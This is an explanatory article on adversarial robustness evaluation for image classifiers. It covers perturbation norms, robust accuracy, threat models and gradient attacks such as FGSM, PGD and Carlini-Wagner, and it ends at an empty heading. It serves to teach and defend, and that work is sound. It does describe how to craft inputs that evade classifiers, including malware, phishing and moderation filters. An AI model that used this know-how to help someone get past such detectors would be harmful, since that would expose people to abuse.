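# Adversarial robustness evaluation: measuring worst-case error with deliberately perturbed inputs

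## What an adversarial robustness test measures

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests a machine-learning system by having the evaluator act as an attacker. The evaluator takes inputs the system normally handles well, alters them to cause an error, and counts how often it makes one. The resulting error rate estimates how badly the system could do against a malicious user.

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The limits usually keep the altered input looking ordinary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a classifier labels one photograph "panda" and a second one something else, although the two look identical to a person.

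The obvious reason to look for such inputs is that someone may attack the system. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention malicious programs that evade a malware detector and advertisements that get past an ad-blocker. The search is also useful when there is no attacker, because it shows how badly the system could fail by chance. Attacks on the inputs of a finished model are one branch of adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in this field by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

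### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the definitions come from image classification. A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a row of numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. For MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, the row has 784 entries, one per pixel. A neural network converts the row into one score per label, called a *logit*, and predicts the label with the highest logit.

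Training requires a single number for how wrong the model is on a given input, called the *loss*. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label, after its logits are converted into probabilities. A probability of 0.9 on the true label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Developers train a network by calculating how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. An attacker can do the same calculation with respect to the input. The result, the *input gradient*, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses these rates to adjust the pixels so that the loss increases, without changing the model.

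People were evading simpler classifiers before anyone evaded a neural network. Spammers misspelled telltale words or padded their messages with words from legitimate mail. Early theory covered linear classifiers and some close relatives. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended it to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. The main targets, detectors of malicious PDF files, proved easy to evade. The simulated attacker follows the gradient to lower a file's "malicious" score while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. In a PDF, the attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any.

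In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. They found a slightly altered version of every image they tried that was misclassified, and they did so for every network they studied.

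### The size of a change

The attacker changes the input x by adding a row of numbers, δ. To define a "slight" change, evaluators measure the size of δ with one of four *ℓp norms*. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4), the four values are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

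Different norms describe different kinds of tampering. A limit on ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while a limit on ℓ0 or ℓ1 favours large changes to a few pixels. In the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2024) names ℓ∞ as the most common choice and compares an ℓ∞ alteration that is hard to see with an ℓ1 alteration that is obvious. The largest change allowed is the *perturbation budget*, ε. It has to be small enough that the true label stays the same, because otherwise a changed prediction might be correct. The choice of ε depends on the attacker one has in mind.

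### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overstate it

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. For N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

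The *worst-case error* is one minus robust accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is permitted. It also cannot rise as ε grows.

An evaluator cannot try every allowed perturbation. CIFAR-10, another standard test set, consists of small colour pictures with 3,072 entries each. If each entry may move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, it has up to 17 possible values, so each picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 possible versions, a number with 3,780 digits. The evaluator therefore runs an attack, which is a search for one δ that causes an error.

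If that search finds an input that fools the model, it proves that an error exists within the budget, and anyone can check the result by running the input through the model. A failed search is weaker evidence, because there may be no such input or the search may have missed it. An evaluator who counts an input as robust whenever the attack fails therefore gets a figure that is either right or too high. If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images and an attack breaks 300 of those 900, the measured robust accuracy is 60%, and the true value is 60% or less. A better attack can lower the figure to 45%, but no attack can raise it. Goodfellow (2018) makes the same point in *New CleverHans Feature*, in terms of error rather than accuracy. The error rate that attacks achieve is a lower bound on the true worst-case error.

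*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that the average loss on fresh test data is as likely to be too high as too low, whereas the loss under an attack can only underestimate the worst case, by an unknown amount. Uesato and colleagues retested existing defences with their own attacks, leaving the models unchanged, and found some very large gaps. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, was 75% under the attack first used to evaluate it and below 10% under theirs. The accuracy of another defence, for the large photographs of the ImageNet collection, fell from 75% to 0%.

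*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out an ambiguity in scores from AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind a widely used ranking of robust models. A high score can result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Worst cases and bad luck

*Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, describes the usual measure of a classifier as the "fraction of mistakes during testing". A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate this average, but it barely reflects rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so they would almost certainly miss the difference between this system and one that never fails, but a deliberate search can find it.

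Random noise raises a classifier's error much less than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST digits, each with a test error of about 2%. Adversarial changes made separately for each network raised its error to 100%, with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel on a scale where the full range from black to white is 1. Random noise of the same size gave errors between 2.2% and 2.6%, barely higher than with no noise. When the noise had a typical size of 1, the digits were barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

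A model can do well under random noise and still have zero robust accuracy. But if no permitted change causes an error, then no random change of permitted size does either. Robust accuracy at a small budget ε gives no guarantee about natural corruption such as fog or motion blur, which can alter many pixels by far more than ε.

### Two ways to pose the search

An attacker can fix the budget and look for the most damaging change within it:

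maximise the loss on (x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Or the attacker can insist on an error and look for the cheapest way to get one:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In lecture slides, Chan (2020) calls these the maximum-loss attack and the minimum-distance attack. They are also called the *fixed-budget attack* and the *minimum-norm attack*, respectively. Biggio and colleagues set a fixed limit on the size of the change, and Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change. In both versions, the altered input must also remain valid, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

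A fixed-budget attack shows at most whether the model can be made to misclassify each input at one chosen ε. The attack uses the loss only as a guide, because a change can raise the loss and still leave the correct label ranked first. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, and the share of test inputs whose distance is greater than ε estimates robust accuracy at any ε. As with a fixed-budget attack, this estimate can be too high but not too low, because the distance returned is at least as large as the true smallest distance.

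### A worked example

For a linear classifier, one can solve both problems exactly by hand. Suppose the input x has three entries and the score is the weighted sum w·x, with weights w = (1, −2, 1) and no bias term. A positive score means the predicted label is right, and a score of zero or less counts as an error. With more than two labels, the logit of the true label minus the highest other logit replaces this score.

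The input x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) has a score of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so an attacker has to lower the score by 0.6.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, every entry may move by the same amount, so the attacker should decrease entries with positive weights and increase those with negative weights. Moving every entry by t lowers the score by t × (1 + 2 + 1) = 4t, so the smallest sufficient t is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Under ℓ2, the shortest sufficient change points directly opposite w, whose length is √6, and the distance is 0.6/√6, or about 0.245. Under ℓ1, the limit applies to the total absolute change, so the attacker should change only the second entry, whose weight has the largest size, 2. The distance is 0.6/2 = 0.3.

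| Norm | Smallest size | Change δ | Altered input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.15 | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15) | (0.45, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.05 = 0 |
| ℓ2 | about 0.245 | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0 |
| ℓ1 | 0.3 | (0, 0.3, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0 |

The ℓ1 solution changes a single entry, so the smallest ℓ0 size is 1. This gives four different numbers for one model and one input. A value of 0.15 does not indicate less robustness than 0.3, because the two measure different things.

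The fixed-budget version uses the same arithmetic. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst score an attacker can reach is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still positive, so the input counts as robust. With a budget of 0.2, the worst score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, an error, at the altered input (0.4, 0.3, 0). Now suppose a careless evaluator with the same budget of 0.2 only tries making everything brighter, adding 0.2 to each entry. The score of (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.6, unchanged from the original, so this attack fails even though a better one with the same budget causes an error.

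For a linear model, the formula covers every possible change, so 0.15 is a proven minimum. The exact minimum for a neural network is usually too hard to compute, although some methods can prove a weaker guarantee for some models.

The example also shows why random noise has so little effect. A lecture from MIT gives the general rule that the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget ε shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For an MNIST image with 784 weights of equal size m, that shift is 784εm. If each pixel instead moves by ε up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only √784εm, or 28εm. The deliberate change therefore shifts the score 28 times as much while moving each pixel by the same amount, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels.

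Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. Their linear model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and a single step along the sign of the input gradient did reliably make them misclassify. The explanation has not held up as well as the attack. It assumes that a picture and its adversarial counterpart lie in a region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that the two lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random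 one. The cancellation argument about noise is still a good way to understand why direction matters so much, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

### Adversarial training

The main defence turns the attack into a training method. In *adversarial training*, developers attack the model as it learns and train it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one problem inside another:

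choose parameters θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within the permitted changes.

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The inner problem cannot be solved exactly for a network, so training also uses an attack to approximate it.

An early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. That was modest even then, but when Uesato and colleagues tested several defences a year later, adversarial training was the only one whose accuracy did not collapse.

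Adversarial training has become the normal way to build a robust classifier. All 30 models that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 had been trained this way, 22 of them against ℓ∞ changes alone. A model trained only against ℓ∞ changes may be substantially weaker against changes concentrated on a few pixels.

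## Choosing the threat model

The same classifier can score 60% against one attacker and 0% against another, so a robustness figure is only meaningful alongside a description of the attacker, called the *threat model*. It covers what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they may change and how many attempts they get. The evaluator should settle all four before running any attack.

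### What the attacker wants

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), groups attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An *availability breakdown* stops other people from using the system, a *privacy compromise* extracts information about the model or its training data, and an *integrity violation* makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. An *evasion attack* is an integrity violation in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model makes an error.

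For evasion attacks, the evaluator has to decide which errors count. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a model's true robust accuracy against untargeted attacks is never higher than against targeted ones. If there are only two labels, the two goals are the same.

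Published success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks may not be directly comparable. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of images the model originally classified correctly, but divide targeted successes by the number of all test images. The model described earlier lost 300 of its 900 correctly classified images to an attack, so the untargeted success rate is 33%. Its robust accuracy is 60% because that figure is a share of all 1,000 test images, so the two percentages don't add up to 100%.

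Many real attackers care about only one kind of error. A spammer wants spam to reach the inbox and gains nothing when the filter blocks a genuine message. An evaluation for that attacker should perturb only spam messages and measure wrongly blocked mail separately.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks. Black-box attacks differ further in what the system reveals.

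| What the attacker has | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture, training data and details of any defence | White-box | An insider with a copy of the whole system |
| Some of these, such as the architecture without the parameters | Gray-box | Someone who knows which public model a company adapted |
| The model's scores for inputs they submit | Black-box, score-based | A customer of a cloud service that returns confidence scores |
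| Only the final labels | Black-box, decision-based | A user who sees whether an upload appears |
| No outputs at all | Black-box, transfer-based | Someone who attacks a substitute model and hopes the same input works on the real one |

Evaluators often give the attacker full knowledge even when real attackers have much less, because robust accuracy covers every permitted change, whether or not a real attacker would find it. An attacker with access to the gradients can usually search better, so a white-box attack usually gives an estimate closer to the true value. Vassilev and colleagues likewise give testing against worst-case attackers as the main reason for analysing white-box attacks.

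Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model or query the real one and learn from its answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

The result of a full-knowledge (white-box) evaluation is misleading when people treat it as a forecast of real attacks. A white-box robust accuracy of 10% means that damaging changes exist for at least 90% of the test inputs. The share of real attacks that succeed may be lower, because real attackers may never find those changes. A developer who looks only at the white-box figure may therefore reject a cheap measure that would stop most of the system's real attackers.

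An intermediate threat model lets the attacker search for adversarial inputs without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same search procedure as a gradient-based attacker, but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best.

A threat model that gives the attacker full knowledge of the system can still exclude simple attacks if it tightly limits changes to the input. For example, an attacker who knows every parameter but can change each pixel by only 3% can't crop the picture, which anyone with a photo editor can do.

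### What the attacker may change

An evasion attack requires control over the input, which Vassilev and colleagues call *testing data control*. How much the attacker controls depends on the application. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five levels of control, from the most restricted attacker to the least.

| Permitted input | What limits the attacker | Example |
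|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Must start from a given input and make a change nobody can detect | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Must start from a given input and keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that seems genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise that fools face-recognition cameras without alarming the guards |
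| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries the required content | Sending spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The first two levels fix the *starting point*, the original input that the attacker alters. Someone who wants to stream a particular boxing match has to start with that match, but a spammer can write a new message from scratch, so measuring that message's distance from an existing one would make little sense.

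Most evaluations of image classifiers use a simpler rule than any of these. The attacker receives a random test image and may add any change whose ℓp norm is at most ε. A computer can check this rule instantly, whereas it may take a person to judge whether an edit preserves a picture's content.

### Norms and standard budgets

To use this rule, the evaluator chooses a norm that fits the expected tampering and then a value of ε. One way to set ε is to increase it until reviewers start to disagree about the true label, then choose a value safely below that point.

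Most evaluators use standard perturbation budgets. Scionis and colleagues list the reference budgets for AutoAttack as 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 3.0 and 40 in the same norms on ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is a change of eight steps, or about 3% of the full range.

These values were set largely by convention. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against changes of up to 8/255, and that budget became the usual one for later comparisons. Among the defences that Dong and colleagues compared, another CIFAR-10 model used 0.031, which is almost the same, while one with provable guarantees used 2/255. Three ImageNet defences used 16/255, four times today's reference value. The reference values make models comparable, but they don't mark a boundary between safe and dangerous changes. Scionis and colleagues call testing at a single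 ε arbitrary.

The budgets for different norms are also not equivalent. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If an attacker moves every value by the full 8/255, the altered picture lies at a corner of the permitted ℓ∞ region. Its ℓ2 distance from the original is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

which is about 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In ℓ1, the same change measures 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96, eight times the budget of 12.

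The ℓ2 budget of 0.5, however, lets an attacker move a single value by half the full range, 16 times as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows. The next table shows what each budget permits when the attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture or concentrates it on one value. The ImageNet rows assume the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

| Data set and norm | Budget | Every value moves equally by | One value alone can move by |
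|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 127.5 steps |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 12 | 1 step | 255 steps |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2 steps | 255 steps |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 40 | 0.07 steps | 255 steps |

For each data set, every budget permits some changes that the other two forbid. A model's robust accuracy under one norm therefore doesn't bound its robust accuracy under another, and models can rank differently under different norms.

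Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change in any ℓp norm. In a CIFAR-sized picture whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 values, from one extreme to the other. The change measures 1 in ℓ∞, 9.8 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1, which is 32, 20 and 8 times the respective budgets. A larger ε would not fix this, because it would also allow changes of the same size that are obvious or destroy the content.

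### How many attempts the attacker gets

Repeated attempts can make an attacker likely to succeed even when the error rate is small. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at 35 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer.

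A limit on attempts only affects attackers who need the real system's answers. Someone with a copy of the model can test millions of perturbed inputs on their own computer and submit only the one that works. The evaluator should set separate limits on the attacker's submissions to the live system and on the computation the attacker may do elsewhere.

The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of effort, because it leaves out the attacker's expertise and time. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

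The threat model should also specify whether the developer or the attacker moves first. In a standard evaluation, the developer finalises the model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker had to commit to a method first, the developer could collect examples of it and train the model to recognise them. Spammers and spam filter operators take turns, so a defence that would fail a standard evaluation may still be useful for a while.

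### Do small changes resemble real attacks?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the usual small-change rule had little to do with security. More than fifty papers on defences used it but only occasionally mentioned real-world examples. Perhaps the most common was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. A driver who wants to avoid a traffic camera can cover the number plate with simulated mud. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems.

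Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rule, here an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their attack left each digit and a narrow margin around it untouched and changed the background pixels freely. A person could still read the digits, but the model's robust accuracy was 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the model's parameters and caused an error after a median of six queries.

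In a *test set attack*, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Although adversarial training is meant to make models more robust, it can make this attack easier. In Dong and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.6% and an adversarially trained one had 87.3%, so an attacker who submits random unaltered pictures would succeed 7.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 12.7% of the time against the adversarially trained one.

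Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how to weigh such errors. He argued that for security, it matters whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. He proposed judging a defence by the mixture of ordinary and hostile inputs it will face. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a gradient attack at 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 48.3%. Adversarial training therefore gains 48.3 percentage points on attacked inputs, but it loses 5.3 on ordinary ones. If all errors count equally, a rough calculation shows that it reduces total errors once attacks make up more than 5.3/(5.3 + 48.3), or about 10%, of the inputs. A stronger attack on the trained network would raise that threshold.

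The evidence about real attackers mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 evasive ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that these pages used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Fraud against face recognition looks similar. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it, some by people who wore masks or held up pictures of someone else.

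This evidence could miss effective gradient attacks, because the phishing study examined only pages on which the detector was uncertain. Such an attack might make the detector confidently wrong, which would have kept the page out of the study. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Defenders of small-change tests can reply that these tests set a precise minimum requirement. A change too small to affect what a picture shows should not affect its label either. Gilmer and colleagues accept this as a reason to study small changes, but not as a security argument.

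A small-change test can support a security argument when the real attacker can make those small changes as well as larger ones. Suppose an attacker may edit a photo in any way that preserves its content. These edits include every change within a suitably small ℓ∞ budget, so the model's robust accuracy against the attacker cannot be higher than its robust accuracy within that budget. A low score on the small-change test therefore means that robust accuracy against the real attacker is also low. As the MNIST experiment showed, a high score doesn't establish robustness against an attacker who has other options.

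The argument fails if the real attacker can't make the small changes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes this problem for network intrusion detectors. Their measurements are tightly linked, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely, and outsiders usually can't query the detector. A poor score in a test that ignores these constraints may greatly exaggerate the danger.

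The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a high score on small changes means a system is secure. It is much weaker against using the test to find faults, especially in image classifiers, where an attacker often controls every pixel. There is also some evidence that training on small changes helps under other threat models. Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were more robust even to attacks they had not been trained for, but the tests covered only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, which are very different from redrawing the background.

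### A specification for an image-moderation filter

As an example of a content-preserving attack, Gilmer and colleagues use a social media site that automatically blocks intimate photos posted without the subject's consent. The attacker wants to post a particular photo of a particular person and doesn't mind if the editing is obvious, as long as the person remains recognisable.

The specification below requires a small-change test as a minimum and adds a test against the attacker the site expects. The numbers are illustrative, and a real site would base its own on its records. The evaluator would use photos of consenting adults.

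| | Minimum requirement | Expected attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Change "block" to "allow" | Change "block" to "allow" |
| Access | Parameters and gradients | Only whether each upload appears |
| Starting point | A given prohibited photo | A given prohibited photo |
| Permitted edits | Any change of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ to the filter's input | Cropping, borders, blurring, recolouring, stickers and drawn lines, in any combination |
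| Attempts | Unlimited queries, within a stated amount of computation | 20 uploads per photo, each from a new account |
| What counts as a break | The filter allows the altered input | The filter allows the upload, and two of three reviewers agree that it is still an intimate photo of the same person |

The expected attacker needs a new account for each upload because the site closes an account after its first blocked photo. The evaluator applies the site's usual resizing and compression to every upload before it reaches the filter, since these steps might remove the edit's effect. An allowed photo still counts as a break if the site later removes it after other users report it, because people could see it in the meantime.

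A photo that the filter allows without editing also counts as broken. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 prohibited photos and the filter blocks 940 unaltered. The expected attacker gets edited versions of 310 of those past the filter, but the reviewers decide that 30 no longer show a recognisable person. That leaves 280 successful attacks, so the filter withstands the attack on 940 − 280 = 660 photos, and its measured robust accuracy is 66%. The evaluator reports this separately from the result of the small-change test.

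The 66% applies to an attacker who needs one particular photo. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a troll who wants to post any objectionable picture. If the troll picks three photos at random from the same collection and has 20 uploads for each, the chance of getting at least one past the filter is 1 − 0.66³, or about 71%. The specification for this attacker should limit the total number of uploads, let the attacker choose the starting photo and count a single success as a break.

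## Crafting adversarial examples with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can calculate the input gradient with one *forward pass*, which runs the network on the input to get its logits, and one *backward pass*, which works back from the loss to the input. Researchers usually measure an attack's compute by the number of passes it needs.

### One large step

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

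x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full ℓ∞ budget, in the direction that raises the loss.

No ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier can do better than FGSM with the same perturbation limit. In the earlier three-entry example, FGSM produces the same worst-case change that was calculated by hand.

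FGSM can also cause many errors in a neural network with only two passes. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified most of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But a network is not linear, so its gradient at x only describes the loss very close to x. If the loss curves, a large step in the direction FGSM chooses can fail to produce an adversarial example.

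A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the attacker can change a single number by δ, up to ε = 1 in either direction. Let the *correctness margin*, which is the true label's logit minus the highest other logit, be

m(δ) = 0.2 − δ + δ².

The model is right as long as the margin m is positive. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.2 and its slope is −1, so increasing δ lowers the margin. FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.2 − 1 + 1 = 0.2, and the attack fails. The model is wrong for every δ between about 0.276 and 0.724, where the margin is negative, but FGSM's single step skips this range.

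Two steps of 0.25 do better. The first reaches δ = 0.25, where the margin is 0.0125 and the slope is −0.5, so the attack continues in the same direction. The second reaches δ = 0.5, where the margin is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.05, so the model makes an error.

FGSM would also have succeeded with a budget of 0.5, because its single step would have ended at δ = 0.5. An evaluator who relied on FGSM would therefore record this input as broken at ε = 0.5 but robust at ε = 1. That cannot be true, because the larger budget permits every change the smaller one does.

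### Many small steps

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η × sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ)),

where η is the step size. P is the *projection*, which replaces any point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. The attack climbs the loss, despite its name, because going up the loss is the same as going down its negative. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an early version by Kurakin and colleagues, who found that it produced better results than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues then used PGD both to train their models and to test them.

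The projection depends on the norm. The next table shows what it does to the change δ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Norm | Budget | δ after projection | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | Cut each entry back to the budget |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | Shrink the whole change to the permitted length |
| ℓ1 | 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | Take the same amount off each entry, stopping at zero, until the total fits |
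| ℓ0 | 1 | (0, 0.8) | Keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero |

The attack also clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Under ℓ2, it replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient rescaled to a standard length, so that a weak gradient doesn't produce a tiny step. It can start from the original input or from a random point within the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from several random starts.

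PGD takes little compute and often works well, but its result depends on a step size that the evaluator has to choose. It also tests only one value of ε, so it doesn't give the smallest change that would cause an error.

### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that makes the model predict a chosen wrong label, t. Gradient descent can't work directly with the condition "the predicted label is t", because the label jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

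‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ),

f(x′) = max(highest logit other than t's − logit of t, −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty f is the amount by which the target label's score falls below the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's score is higher by κ, which gives a more confident error.

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the change. In the one-dimensional example, the penalty equals the margin when the margin is positive and is zero otherwise, so the attack minimises δ² + c × max(m(δ), 0). This objective is lowest at δ = c/(2 + 2c), as long as the model is still right at that point. With c = 1, that gives δ = 0.25, where the margin is still 0.0125, so the attack fails. For any c above about 1.24, the minimum is at δ ≈ 0.276, the true smallest change.

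A very large c leaves the lowest point where it is but makes it harder to reach. If c = 100 and each step is 0.01 times the gradient, the first step goes from δ = 0 to δ = 1, past all the errors. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar pattern on MNIST. Their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, but with c above 1 it always succeeded and found larger changes than necessary.

The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. It runs the whole optimisation with one value of c, then repeats it with a higher value after a failure or a lower one after a success. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. The high step count was largely a precaution, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result for a given c.

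Carlini and Wagner also had to keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping values to that range after every step can disrupt an optimiser that uses earlier steps to compute the next one, so they wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised w. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo a very small change. When it did, they changed one pixel at a time until the attack worked again. In one case, they made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale.

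Carlini and Wagner's attack builds on the one that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, which also added a weighted loss to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy loss with a difference of logits, and this choice mattered a great deal in their experiments. They also changed the optimiser and the treatment of pixel limits, so the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) somewhat undersells their attack when it says that the loss is the only difference between the two formulations.

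Their attack overturned a prominent result. *Defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The attack's main drawback was that it had to repeat the search over c for every input.

### Choosing the step size automatically

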